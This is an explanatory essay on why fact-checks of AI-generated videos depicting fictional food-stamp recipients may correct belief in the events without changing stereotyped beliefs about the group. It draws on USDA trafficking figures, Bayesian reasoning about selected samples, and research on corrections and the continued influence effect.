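# Why debunking fails when fabricated clips are believed as typical rather than true

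## Believing a clip and believing it is typical

In the autumn of 2025, during a US federal government shutdown, AI-generated videos of fictional food-stamp recipients spread on TikTok, X and other platforms. Fact-checkers soon established that the scenes had never happened. Some viewers accepted this but still treated the videos as a fair picture of food-stamp recipients. Debunking, the practice of publicly showing a claim to be false, usually addresses whether a particular event happened. But viewers also draw conclusions about a whole group from a picture of one member, and correcting the picture may not change those conclusions.

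### The food-stamp clips

"Food stamps" is the old and still common name for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal program that helps poor households buy food. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) runs it, and USDA's *Nutrition Assistance Program Report* (2026) put the number of participants at 42.2 million in February 2025. In late October the program was in the news and its recipients had reason to worry about groceries, because the shutdown was about to interrupt benefits from November 1.

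The best documented clip lasts fifteen seconds. A reporter holding a Fox 5 Atlanta microphone interviews a woman on a sidewalk, who says she gets over $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells $2,000 worth of them "for about $1,200 to $1,500 cash." In the Lead Stories fact-check *Video of Atlanta Lady Saying She Sells Her $2,000 In SNAP*, Duke (2025) traced the clip to a TikTok channel that had posted it on October 28 with "AI-generated" in the description. Its maker had used Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video app, and the clip carried a visible Sora watermark. It had nearly 500,000 views on TikTok alone when the technology site Futurism wrote about it in *Racist Influencers Using OpenAI's Sora*, and the news site AfroTech gave a total of more than 1.7 million. Other accounts copied it without the disclaimer.

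Many similar clips circulated. The health policy organization KFF monitored social media during the shutdown, and its *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* describes clips that reached millions of views within days. Most showed Black women arguing with store employees about their benefits, stealing groceries, or boasting of living on public assistance without a job, in line with the old "welfare queen" stereotype. The genre crossed political lines. Thompson (2025), in *Fake Video Of Trump Supporters Without Their Red MAGA Hats*, checked a Sora clip of Trump supporters lining up at a food bank with their red hats off. That clip also had a watermark and a label from its creator.

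The labels did not stop people from taking the clips for real. The New York Times used AI tools to classify comments from more than 3,000 users under the TikTok video about selling stamps, and nearly two-thirds had responded as if it were genuine, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a syndicated copy of the Times article. Commenters are not a representative sample of viewers, and the Times could not tell whether inauthentic accounts had contributed to the conversation. Still, the figure makes it hard to believe that a visible watermark is enough to convince most viewers that a clip is fake.

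Professional editors did no better. On October 31 Fox News published an article headlined "SNAP beneficiaries threaten to ransack stores over government shutdown," which presented several other AI-made clips as the complaints of real recipients. In one, a woman declares that taxpayers are responsible for taking care of her children. After critics pointed out that the clips were AI-made, Fox replaced the headline with one that called them "AI videos" and focused on their popularity. The news site Blavity compared the two versions and noted that Fox had also removed a sub-heading about a mother who wanted taxpayers to feed her children. Fox added an editor's note admitting that the article had not said the videos appeared to be AI-generated, and later took the article down.

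In *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People*, Wilkins wrote for Futurism that the rewritten article kept the woman's quotation, now acknowledging that the video appeared to be AI-generated, and still argued that SNAP spoils its recipients. Wilkins is hostile to Fox, so his account of the article's argument calls for some caution. But if he is right, the editors gave up the claim that a particular woman had said these words and kept the general claim they had used her to support.

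Some viewers did the same on their own. Futurism's earlier report described commenters on the Atlanta clip "who realize it's AI, but run with it anyway." Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* describes a user who identified a video as fake but still urged others to share it because it supported their views on SNAP fraud. Jeremy Carrasco, a TikTok creator whose analysis of another clip appears in the forum thread *Fox News has run a report covering a series of AI-generated videos*, expected angry commenters to answer "oh, but it's true anyway" when they learned that clip was AI.

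These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted such viewers. The Times tally doesn't separate them out, because it sorted comments by whether they treated the video as real. A commenter who knew it was fake and agreed with its message would fall into the remaining third, together with everyone who objected to it. We also can't tell from the comments what their writers thought of food stamps beforehand, and viewers had other sources for a low opinion of the program. At a news conference at about this time, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins called it "extremely corrupt," according to a Newsmax story carried by WJBC. The anecdotes do establish that some people know a clip is fake and still agree with its message, without embarrassment.

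### Two beliefs

The position makes sense once two beliefs are kept apart. An **event belief** is the belief that the event in a clip really happened, for example that this woman on this sidewalk said these words to a reporter. A **typicality belief** is the belief that what the clip shows is common or characteristic in a group, here some forty million people, whether or not this event happened. When a typicality belief is about how common something is, its accuracy depends on the **base rate**, the actual share of the group that has the trait or does the thing.

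An **exemplar**, a single case presented as an example of something larger, connects the two beliefs. The case can be real, as when a newspaper opens an article on unemployment with one laid-off welder. The Atlanta woman is an exemplar too, and some of the generalizing is already in her script. She begins with "I" and ends with "we": people say "we're taking advantage, but that's how we get by." The reporter closes by saying that this is the frustration heard in downtown Atlanta. At least one commenter quoted by AfroTech generalized in the same way, writing about what "their" money goes on, though the clip shows only one recipient.

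**Illustrative synthetic media** are AI-made images or video that present an invented person or scene as an example of a type. The more familiar kind of deepfake shows a real, named person saying or doing something they didn't. The Star mentions a TikTok video, viewed more than three million times, in which a voice like Donald Trump's berates his Cabinet over the release of documents on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Showing that the recording is fabricated removes most of its point, which was that Trump said it. A viewer may still think he would say such a thing, but that is a belief about him in particular. The Atlanta woman is unknown to viewers, and their opinion of her doesn't matter. She serves only as an example of other people, and an invented person can do that about as well as a real one.

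Three imaginary viewers show which belief a fact-check addresses. Anna thinks the interview took place and that food-stamp recipients commonly sell their benefits. Ben saw the watermark and knows the woman was computer-generated, but he also thinks recipients commonly sell their benefits. Carla believes neither claim. All three read Duke's fact-check, which points out that the channel acknowledges its content is AI-generated, that Fox 5's website has no such video, and that a veteran of the station did not recognize the reporter.

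Anna learns that she was wrong about the interview. Whether she also changes her mind about recipients depends on whether the clip was her reason for that opinion or merely agreed with it. Ben learns nothing, and he could agree with every sentence of the fact-check and still share the video again that afternoon. Carla had no mistake to correct. So the fact-check succeeds in showing that the interview was fabricated, but the only belief it contradicts is Anna's belief that it was real.

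Ordinary debunking works best for the fourth combination. Dan believes the woman is real but thinks she is a rare cheat. His only error is about the event, and the fact-check corrects it. If most viewers were like Dan, fact-checks would usually be enough.

If researchers ask only whether the video is genuine, Ben and Carla will get the same score because both answer no, even though they disagree about what matters for food-stamp policy. To find out whether a correction worked on Ben, researchers have to ask him something like how many recipients he thinks sell their benefits.

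Whether Ben is right depends on what he means by "It's true anyway." He can mean that some people sell their food stamps, which is beyond dispute. Mulvihill's Associated Press report *Trump vows to fight 'fraud' in SNAP benefits for 42 million Americans* (2025) quotes a recipient in Camden, New Jersey, who has seen people sell benefits to corner stores for cash. He can mean that selling is common, which a number could show to be mistaken. Or he can mean that selling is what such people are like, a claim that need not commit him to any particular share and that he can defend with a handful of cases. A viewer can easily shift between these meanings and, when challenged on the second, retreat to the first.

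### What the official figures say

USDA's own publications can partly show how far the clips stray from the truth about the group. This requires reading the publications themselves, because press accounts garble them.

*Characteristics of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Households* (Ward and Monkovic, 2026), a study for USDA, used a sample of 44,891 households from fiscal year 2024. Non-Hispanic white people made up 35.5% of participants, non-Hispanic African Americans 24.7%, and Hispanic people of any race 16.5%. The records gave no race for another 16.6%. White recipients are therefore the largest group, as KFF reported, but the records do not show a majority. Axios went too far in writing that recipients are predominantly white, since that would be true only if almost nine in ten of those with unknown race were white.

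The clips also mislead about age and work. Children made up 39% of participants and people aged 60 or over another 20%, so at most 41% could resemble the able-bodied adult shouting at a cashier. Among households with children, 54% had earnings. The Atlanta woman's $2,500 a month is far above the $341 that the average household received and the $973 maximum for a family of four.

The share of benefits illegally sold is harder to estimate. Such sales are officially called trafficking, and usually involve a recipient selling benefits to a store for cash at a discount. Wilson (2021), in *The Extent of Trafficking in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, also written for USDA, estimated that 1.6% of benefits were trafficked in 2015–2017, or about $1.0 billion a year. An older definition gives 2.0% and $1.3 billion, because it counts every store that the department permanently disqualified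 for any reason, including stores that later cleared their names. Wilson's estimate was still the most recent when Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* (2025) appeared.

Wilson started from stores that investigators or transaction records had marked as suspicious. Such stores traffic more than others, so he reweighted the results to match all authorized retailers. Investigators also miss some trafficking, which lowers the estimate, but Wilson judged that on balance the method tends to overestimate. The Government Accountability Office was less confident about an earlier estimate of $1 billion a year, and put the possible range at $960 million to $4.7 billion.

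The 1.6% figure is the share of benefit dollars sold, not the share of recipients who sell. Let *s* be the share of dollars sold, *r* the share of recipients who sell, and *f* the average fraction of their benefits that they sell. If sellers receive about as much as everyone else, then *s* = *r* × *f*. The Atlanta woman sells $2,000 of her $2,500, so her *f* is 0.8, and if all sellers were like her, *r* would be 0.016 / 0.8, or 2% of recipients. If sellers typically sold only a tenth of their benefits, the same 1.6% would imply that 16% of recipients sold something. Wilson's estimates cover dollars and stores, so they do not show which figure is closer to the truth. But they are strong evidence that the clip is not typical, because people who sell as large a share as she does could be only a small minority of recipients, even at the top of the auditors' range.

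Someone who looked for the base rate in the news would find several different numbers. Mulvihill describes the 1.6% as benefits stolen from recipients' accounts, which makes the people who sold their benefits look like victims. Wilson also estimated that 12.7% of authorized stores trafficked, but that is a share of stores, not of benefits. The program's payment error rate was 10.93% in fiscal 2024, but Route Fifty explains that this rate measures whether households got the right amount, and USDA calls the errors largely unintentional. The department has more recently suggested that fraud and undetected errors together could cost $9 billion a year or more, without publishing the detailed analysis behind that figure. Ben could take any of these numbers as confirmation of what he already believes.

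There are three views of what happens to the belief that a fabricated clip is typical once the clip is exposed. In the first, viewers get the belief from the event shown, so correcting the event is enough. In the second, any vivid example changes people's estimate of how common something is, even if they know the example was invented. In the third, viewers already held the belief, and the clip only gave them something to share. These views differ on four questions: whether knowing that a clip is fake cancels its influence, whether correcting the event or the numbers changes beliefs about the group, what viewers can learn from labels and watermarks, and how large and lasting the effect on a population is.

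## How much one clip should change an estimate about a group

The three views describe what viewers do with a clip. Whether viewers are making a mistake depends on what the clip gives them reason to believe, and that depends much less on whether the clip is genuine than on how it came to be filmed and posted.

### Adding up cases

Take Carla, who believed neither the Atlanta interview nor its message. She need not think that nobody sells food stamps. Suppose her best guess is that 5% of recipients do, and that she holds it about as firmly as someone who happened to know forty recipients, two of whom sold their benefits. (The 5% is only for illustration, though it lies between the 2% and the 16% derived above from Wilson's estimate.)

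Carla meets another recipient, picked at random, and learns that he sells his benefits. It is as if she knew three sellers among forty-one people, so her estimate should rise slightly, to 3/41, or 7.3%. If she instead met ten random recipients and all were sellers, her estimate should rise to 12/50, or 24%.

Statisticians describe an uncertain share like this with a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, whose mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Carla's is Beta(2, 38), which has a mean of 5% and puts 95% of the probability between roughly 0.6% and 13.5%. Each randomly drawn member who does the thing adds one to *a*, and each who doesn't adds one to *b*. The two steps above therefore give Beta(3, 38) and Beta(12, 38).

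What most people know about a group may deserve less weight than forty cases. Nisbett and Kunda (1985), in *Perception of Social Distributions*, asked University of Michigan students to guess how often their fellow students did seventeen things, such as playing tennis, getting drunk or coming late to class. The typical guess at an average was about as accurate as the average of two students drawn at random, and the guesses were too high for thirteen of the seventeen behaviors. Carla presumably knows less about food-stamp recipients than students know about one another. If her 5% deserves the weight of only two cases, it becomes Beta(0.1, 1.9), and if one recipient drawn at random turns out to be a seller, her estimate should rise to 1.1/3, or 37%. So one case can justify a large change in the estimate of someone who knows little, provided that the case is random.

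### Cases that someone picked

A **selected sample** consists of cases that someone chose because they show a trait, rather than at random. The interview with the Atlanta woman is one such case. Even if she had been real, people would have shared it because of what she said, and an interview with a recipient who told the reporter that she spends her benefits on groceries would not have reached 1.7 million views.

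Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can take this into account. Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Changing your mind about the data*, write it with the sampling process included:

P(*h* | *x*, *s*) ∝ P(*x* | *h*, *s*) P(*h*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the group, *x* is what the person saw, and *s* is how the sample came about. P(*h*) is the probability of *h* before the person saw *x*. P(*x* | *h*, *s*) is the probability of seeing *x* if *h* is true and the sample came about through *s*. An observation supports a high rate only if it is more probable at a high rate than at a low one.

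Let *p* be the true share of sellers. A recipient drawn at random is a seller with probability *p*, so meeting one is twice as probable at 10% as at 5%. Now suppose that people with phones watch *n* random recipients and post a clip if at least one of them sells. The probability of a clip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gets close to 1 for almost any *p* once *n* is large. Starting from Beta(2, 38), Carla should end up here:

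| Recipients watched | Estimate if a genuine clip appears | Estimate if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| 40 | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.01% | 0.2% |

With 42 million recipients and nearly everyone carrying a phone, the realistic case is at the bottom of the table or beyond it. A clip of someone selling benefits would turn up whether one recipient in a thousand did it or half of them did, so Carla should keep her estimate at about 5%.

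She should also keep the same estimate after seeing a fabricated clip. The maker of the Atlanta video typed a description into Sora, and could have done so even if no recipient had ever sold anything. The video may be some evidence of what its maker expected people to share, but the probability that someone would make it hardly depends on *p*.

A genuine but selected clip is therefore almost as poor evidence about the rate as a fake one, which is a problem for debunking. A viewer who thought the clip was real but reasoned correctly would have stayed near 5%, so she has nothing to revise when she learns that it was made with AI. A viewer who jumped to 20% mistakenly treated one posted case as a measure of how common such cases are. The fact-check discredits this clip but doesn't correct that mistake, so she can make it again as soon as somebody films a real seller.

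### When a clip should count for something

"Almost equally" allows for a few exceptions. A genuine clip, however selected, rules out a rate of zero. This makes no practical difference under Beta(2, 38), which already gives zero almost no probability. The looser Beta(0.1, 1.9) gives about an 18% chance that none of the 42 million recipients sells benefits. Someone who starts with that distribution should raise their estimate from 5% to about 6.1% after seeing a genuine clip and leave it unchanged after seeing a fake, so the fact-check matters by about one percentage point. Even that difference is doubtful for food stamps, since the recipient in Camden quoted by the Associated Press had already seen people sell their benefits.

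Failure to find genuine cases can also be informative, as the right-hand column of the table shows. If many people had searched hard for real sellers to film and found none, Carla should lower her estimate a lot. A flood of fakes is only weak evidence of such a failure, because someone who can make a clip in a few minutes has no need to look for a real one.

Suppose that after watching the clip, Carla is 30% confident that it shows a genuine recipient whom a reporter stopped at random, and 70% confident that someone staged or selected it. Her new estimate should be the weighted average, 0.3 × 7.3% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 5.7%. A convincing fact-check should then bring her back down to 5%, so correcting her belief about the event should change her belief about what is typical by only about 0.7 percentage points.

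Even 30% is a high estimate. By her own estimate, a randomly chosen recipient would be a seller only one time in twenty, whereas someone who stages or selects interviews can show a seller every time. She would have to have been about 90% confident that the channel interviewed people at random to still be 30% confident of it after hearing the woman's confession.

### Counting one opinion twice

Ben's case is different, because he knows that the clip is fake and finds it plausible anyway. Suppose he believes that half of all recipients sell their benefits, and holds this belief as firmly as if he had known twenty sellers among forty recipients. When he judges that the Atlanta woman is just what recipients are like, he is applying his 50% to an invented person. The judgment may be a fair expression of what he thinks, but it contains nothing that he didn't think before. If he then counts her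 as one more case, he moves to 21/41, or 51%. Ten fakes that he treats in the same way bring him to 60%, and forty bring him to 75%, without a single fact about any recipient having reached him. (Viewers may also take many similar clips for many separate cases even when they don't know that the clips are fake.)

This is **double-counting**, using a belief to judge that something is plausible and then using the plausibility as evidence for the belief. It is easy to confuse with a legitimate use of prior beliefs. When a viewer doesn't know whether a clip is genuine, what he already believes should affect how credible he finds it. Suppose Ben and Carla both start out thinking the interview is equally likely to be random or staged, and that a staged one would always show a seller. After the confession, Ben should give a one-in-three chance that the interview was random and Carla less than one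 in twenty, simply because Ben thinks sellers are more common. But the same calculation raises Ben's estimate of how common sellers are only from 50% to 50.4%. That figure already accounts for his readiness to believe the clip, so he can't count that readiness as further evidence.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied a closely related mistake in the laboratory. Participants had to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess and mostly withheld those that didn't. Participants knew the rule it followed and had to answer control questions about it before starting.

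In one round the first number was 130, so most people would probably guess "above 100." The computer then showed three more numbers, 130, 150 and 70, and kept back two. It would have shown those two if they had been above 100, so a careful participant would put them at about 70 each and get an average of 103 for all six. Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would say 120. The true answer was 97. The visible numbers seemed to confirm the first guess because that guess had determined which ones the computer showed.

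Enke found that 87% of the participants whose method was consistent enough to identify either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. The experiment measured beliefs about an abstract quantity, so it can't show how people reason about other people, where they have opinions to defend. But it does show that many adults take a selected sample at face value, even with money at stake and the rules explained.

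### Whether people can allow for selection

Klaus Fiedler, a psychologist at Heidelberg University, has argued that this failure is general. According to *Beware of samples!* (2000), people can't observe hidden properties of their environment, such as rates, so they infer them from samples. Proximity, salience and attention all bias those samples, and people lack the "metacognitive ability" to understand and control for how the samples came about. A person can therefore do the arithmetic on a sample quite well and still reach a badly wrong estimate, because the sample was already distorted.

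The argument rests partly on experiments in *A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments* (Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues, 1999). People searched for information themselves before estimating the probability of a rare outcome under some condition. With food stamps, for example, one can start from recipients and check how many sell their stamps, or start from sellers and non-sellers and check how many are recipients. People who started from the condition judged the probability quite accurately. People who started from the outcome collected far too many of the rare cases and based their estimates on those samples, without realizing that their own search had made the rare cases so common. A viewer who scrolls through clips about food-stamp fraud also sees a sample selected by outcome, except that an algorithm and other people's posts determine what he sees.

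Fiedler (2007), in *The ultimate sampling dilemma in experience-based decision making*, points out that the same sample can be unbiased for one inference and biased for another. Genuine footage of people selling benefits could teach a viewer a lot about how the sales work and what stores pay, but nothing about how many recipients take part.

Warning people to ignore information may not stop it from influencing them. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played participants a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. The recording repeated, in slightly different words, the good points of one weak applicant and the bad points of one strong one. Without repetitions, raters had given the weak applicant 46 out of 100 and the strong one 59. With them, the ratings were 56 and 49. Participants told to leave repetitions out of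 their evaluation still rated the weak applicant higher, at 60 to 52. These were judgments of individuals, not groups, and the bias came from repetition, which is another way of counting the same information twice. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, people leaned toward sources they knew to be right only half the time and could report afterwards that they had done so, so people seem able to give weight to a source they know is worthless.

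People do sometimes allow for sampling. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 students to imagine exploring an unknown island. Some read that they had met one man from a tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese, and had to guess what share of the tribe's men were brown and what share were obese. Others read about three such men, or twenty. Most students who read about one man concluded that the whole tribe was brown. They were more cautious about obesity, and their estimates rose with the number of men. When they explained their guesses, 31 of the 46 mentioned that people vary in weight. The students generalized from one case when they thought the group was uniform and were more cautious when they thought it was mixed, as they should be under the Beta calculation.

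People tend to see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own, which is a problem in a case like food stamps. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment by Quattrone and Jones in which Princeton and Rutgers students watched one student make a choice, such as waiting alone or in company, and then predicted what a hundred others had chosen. They generalized more from a student of the other university. A viewer who knows no recipients may similarly generalize from one woman on a sidewalk, the way the explorers generalized from skin color.

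Whether people consider chance or sample size also depends on the subject. In another study that Nisbett and colleagues report, 41% of answers did so when the problems were about measurable things, such as abilities and achievements, compared with 12% when they were about matters of subjective judgment, such as personal preferences and leadership potential. Sales of benefits can in principle be counted, but commenters under the clips mostly treat selling them as a sign of character, which is closer to a subjective judgment.

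People reason better about evidence when they can see that it is a sample. Nisbett and colleagues told 157 students about David, who must choose between two colleges. His friends like one and complain about the other, but his own one-day visits left him with the opposite impression. Of the students who read only this, 74% advised him to follow his own impression. When the story added that he had picked what to see on each campus by dropping a pencil on a list, 56% did, and more of them mentioned the weakness of a small sample. As the researchers noted, this is ironic, because random visits are better evidence than unplanned ones. Students trusted the better sample less because the pencil made them notice that it was only a sample. A feed of clips has the opposite effect, because nothing on the screen reminds viewers that the clips were selected.

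People can even revise a conclusion after learning that they were wrong about how a sample was collected. Hayes and colleagues showed participants twelve small birds from an unexplored island, all with a fictitious substance in their blood, and asked how likely other animals were to have it. Some participants read that a robot had collected the birds with a claw that could pick up only small birds, and others that its camera could detect only animals with the substance. The camera group thought other animals were less likely to have the substance. This was reasonable, because if a robot looks for the substance in any animal and finds only small birds, that is some evidence that other animals lack it. In a later experiment, the researchers told some participants, after they had seen the birds, that there had been a mix-up and the other robot had collected them. These participants changed their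 answers to fit the corrected account.

The participants had a lot of help, since they saw the birds again next to the right robot and had to pass a comprehension test. They were also judging which other animals share a trait, not how common it is among small birds. The question of who else shares a trait also matters for the food-stamp clips, most of which showed Black women. A viewer might realize that the clips are selected for cheating but suppose that the search covered all recipients equally. He could then reason like the camera group and conclude that the cheats are mostly Black women, because he missed that the makers chose the race of the people in their clips as well as the offense.

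Enke's follow-up treatments suggest that many people miss selection they are able to understand because the hidden cases don't come to mind. More participants ignored the hidden numbers when he made the calculation more laborious, even though the numbers were no harder to infer. When he added a line reminding participants of the numbers they did not see, the neglect fell by about half. Fiedler's pessimism therefore fits what people do unprompted better than what they are capable of. But it also fits the half of the neglect that remained after the reminder, and Nisbett and Kunda cite an experiment in which people drew much the same conclusions about a population from a case even when they had been told that it was extreme. A fact-check that deals only with whether an interview took place doesn't give viewers even a reminder like Enke's, because it directs their attention to the one case on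 the screen and away from the recipients nobody filmed.

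## The view that correcting the event is enough

A defender of ordinary fact-checking can accept all of this arithmetic. The viewer who jumped to 20% after one clip reasoned badly, but the clip was still her reason, so once a fact-check discredits it, she has no reason to keep her estimate there. A genuine clip would have misled her in the same way, but the argument requires only that her belief about what is typical depends on her belief that the event happened. If it does, showing her that the event was fabricated also corrects her view of how common such events are.

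### Why beliefs about the group might follow

Suppose Anna starts where Carla did, with the equivalent of two sellers among forty recipients. She then sees five clips like the Atlanta interview and counts each as one more seller among the recipients, so her estimate rises from 5% to 7/45, or 15.6%. If she learns that all five were fabricated and drops them from the count, her estimate returns to 5%, even though she never noticed that anyone had selected the clips.

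If she reads a fact-check of only one clip, however, she drops one case and her estimate falls to 6/44, or 13.6%. To lower it further, the fact-check has to discredit the other four clips as well, which it may do. Once Duke's readers know that the channel behind the Atlanta interview uses AI, they have grounds to discard everything else it posts and perhaps to distrust the whole genre.

Exposing a clip as fabricated can also keep it from new viewers, as when Fox took down its article about the supposed beneficiaries. Fact-checks reach people who never visit a fact-checking site, for example through Community Notes, the short corrections that users can attach to misleading posts on X. *Fact-checking works* (2024), a defense of the practice by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es, reports that fact-checkers' articles were the third most cited source in these notes, and that notes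 linking to them were more likely to gain users' agreement.

Fact-checkers also address more than single events. KFF's account of the food-stamp clips, for example, included figures on the race of participants. A **base-rate correction** gives the true share of people in a group who have some trait, and fact-checkers can include one in the same article that exposes a fake.

### How much corrections reduce belief in a claim

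This view assumes that people accept corrections, and there is good evidence that they do. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports 28 experiments run at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, using 22 articles by local fact-checking organizations on subjects including crime and the economy. Reading a fact-check lowered belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while the false claims had raised it by less than 0.07. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

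*Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) repeated the exercise with 10,600 people and found smaller effects. Each participant completed three trials on claims such as that mRNA vaccines alter human DNA. In each trial, they saw nothing, the misinformation alone, or the misinformation followed by a real fact-check, chosen at random, and then rated the claim's accuracy from 1 to 4. Corrections improved accuracy by 0.16 points, and misinformation reduced it by 0.09. The third of participants who were most skeptical of vaccines moved least in response to corrections, but the misinformation had no detectable effect on them either, and in this they resemble Ben, who had made up his mind before he saw the clip.

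Researchers who combine many experiments usually report *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means that about 62% of people who saw a correction believe the claim less than the average person who saw none. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

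In *Debunking*, Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that corrections had a very large effect, between 1.14 and 1.33. But the misinformation in those experiments had an even larger effect, between 2.41 and 3.08, which suggests that participants were mostly learning something new and had no opinion to defend. For political claims, where people do have opinions, Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, found an average effect of 0.29 among 20,963 participants. They also warned that the effect shrank as experiments came closer to the way people actually encounter fact-checks, and that fact-checks were better at strengthening convictions than at overturning them.

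Science looked like an exception until recently. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their 2023 meta-analysis, which found that debunking had on average no clear effect on false beliefs about science (*d* = 0.11 in the corrected version). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced that result to averaging how much a correction reduced belief, counted as positive, with how much of the misinformation's influence survived, counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight. When Simmons separated the two quantities in the same data, corrections reduced belief by 0.48 and the surviving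 influence was 0.39.

Chan and Albarracin reply that they never suggested corrections have no effect, and put the correction effect alone at 0.39. They defend the pooling partly because only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, and partly because experiments in which corrections failed seem to be missing from the published research. Those missing experiments suggest that the true average is below 0.39, but neither reason shows that corrections don't work. Simmons advises against quoting any of these averages, because they combine very different experiments. So the evidence that corrections reduce false beliefs is much stronger than the evidence for how much they reduce them.

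It is also unclear how long the reductions last. In the seven countries where Porter and colleagues could question people again two weeks later, 39% of the improvement remained, which narrowly missed statistical significance. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* reports two further experiments with 6,983 people, in which the effects of fact-checks largely faded within two weeks, although simple reminders made them last longer. Participants in such experiments also have to look at the correction, which someone scrolling through TikTok can skip.

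### Whether corrections backfire

Fact-checkers once had a more serious worry, that corrections might strengthen the beliefs they were meant to weaken. Wood recalled in IET's *Fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study* that this **backfire effect** was the consensus when he started working on misinformation about five years earlier. He and Porter found no sign of it in the four countries, and it did not appear in the ten-country experiment either.

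Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, looked for backfire where they thought it most likely. The claims came from online discussion of the 2024 Paris Olympics and concerned transgender athletes, security threats and health mandates, subjects on which people might resist a correction to defend their identity. They questioned 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa before and after the Games. They had predicted that a small backfire effect might appear, but the difference was a negligible 0.048. They also note that other researchers have linked some earlier reports of backfire to unreliable measurements.

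One version of the worry was that a fact-check could strengthen belief in a false claim by repeating it, because familiar claims seem truer. Studies have failed to replicate that effect too, according to *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*.

An average near zero could still hide people who move the wrong way. In *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?*, a study of young people in China, 41.4% of those who read a fact-check of one false story moved toward disbelief, 44.5% didn't change, and 14.1% moved in the wrong direction, mostly from uncertainty to belief. Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, so the fact-check may not have caused all of these changes. On balance, a fact-checker who corrects the Atlanta clip has little reason to fear making Ben's opinion worse.

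### The warehouse fire

The best-known objection to relying on corrections is the **continued influence effect**, in which people keep using information in their reasoning after someone has retracted it. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) gave 64 students at the University of Michigan a booklet of thirteen short messages about a warehouse fire, adapted from an earlier experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. The fifth message reported that a closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. One group read in the next message that this was wrong and the closet had been empty. Another group read the same correction in the twelfth message, and a control group read from the start that the closet was empty.

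After ten minutes of unrelated work, the students answered questions that required them to draw conclusions, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Students who read the immediate correction gave an average of 4.0 answers consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas, those who read the later one gave 3.5, and the control group gave 1.3. Yet over 90% of the students in the correction groups remembered the correction. The immediate group had hardly any time to draw conclusions before the correction, so failing to revise old conclusions could not have been the only problem. The students were probably still using the paint and gas to draw new ones.

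A year later, in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert tested whether merely mentioning the paint and gas was enough to make students blame them for the fire. Some students read only that a store across the street sold paint and gas. Although 80% of these students remembered the store, they gave an average of 1.13 answers blaming paint and gas. Students who read about the closet and then the correction gave 3.40, and those who read about the closet with no correction gave 3.88. Paint and gas influenced the students' reasoning when the story made them a possible cause of the fire.

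The researchers also asked directly what was responsible for the fire, and only 13.1% of all the students in that experiment named the paint and gas. But 64.5% referred to them at least once as if they had been there. Asking only the direct question would have missed most of the influence.

In a second experiment, with 81 students, some corrections came with another explanation, gasoline-soaked rags found in suspicious circumstances:

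| What the messages reported | Answers blaming the paint and gas |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 |
| Empty closet throughout, signs of arson | 2.10 |

The correction alone had almost no effect, while the correction with a replacement cause brought students close to the level of those who had never read about the paint and gas. Replacement explanations also seem to help outside laboratory studies of fictional fires. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* (Dolan, 2026) lists them with direct fact-checking among the more successful ways to reduce conspiracy beliefs, though the reductions are modest.

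### Two explanations of what remains

One explanation, which fits the arson result, is that people build a mental model of an event and a retraction leaves a gap in it, so they would rather keep a discredited cause than leave the fire unexplained. Another is that people remember both the claim and its retraction, but the claim comes to mind automatically while the retraction takes effort to recall. The experiments in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* support this second explanation, suggesting that lasting reductions in belief depend heavily on whether people later recognize that they saw a correction.

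*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports a test of the gap explanation on 435 people. Participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, and then that nothing incriminated the company. Either statement could come from a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned the source before reading the statement, and others only afterwards. The source's credibility made a difference only to those who knew it beforehand. If the effect arose purely when people recalled the statements, credibility should have made a difference to both groups, because both knew the sources when they made their judgments. The researchers take this as strong support for the gap explanation, though that explanation could not account for everything they found.

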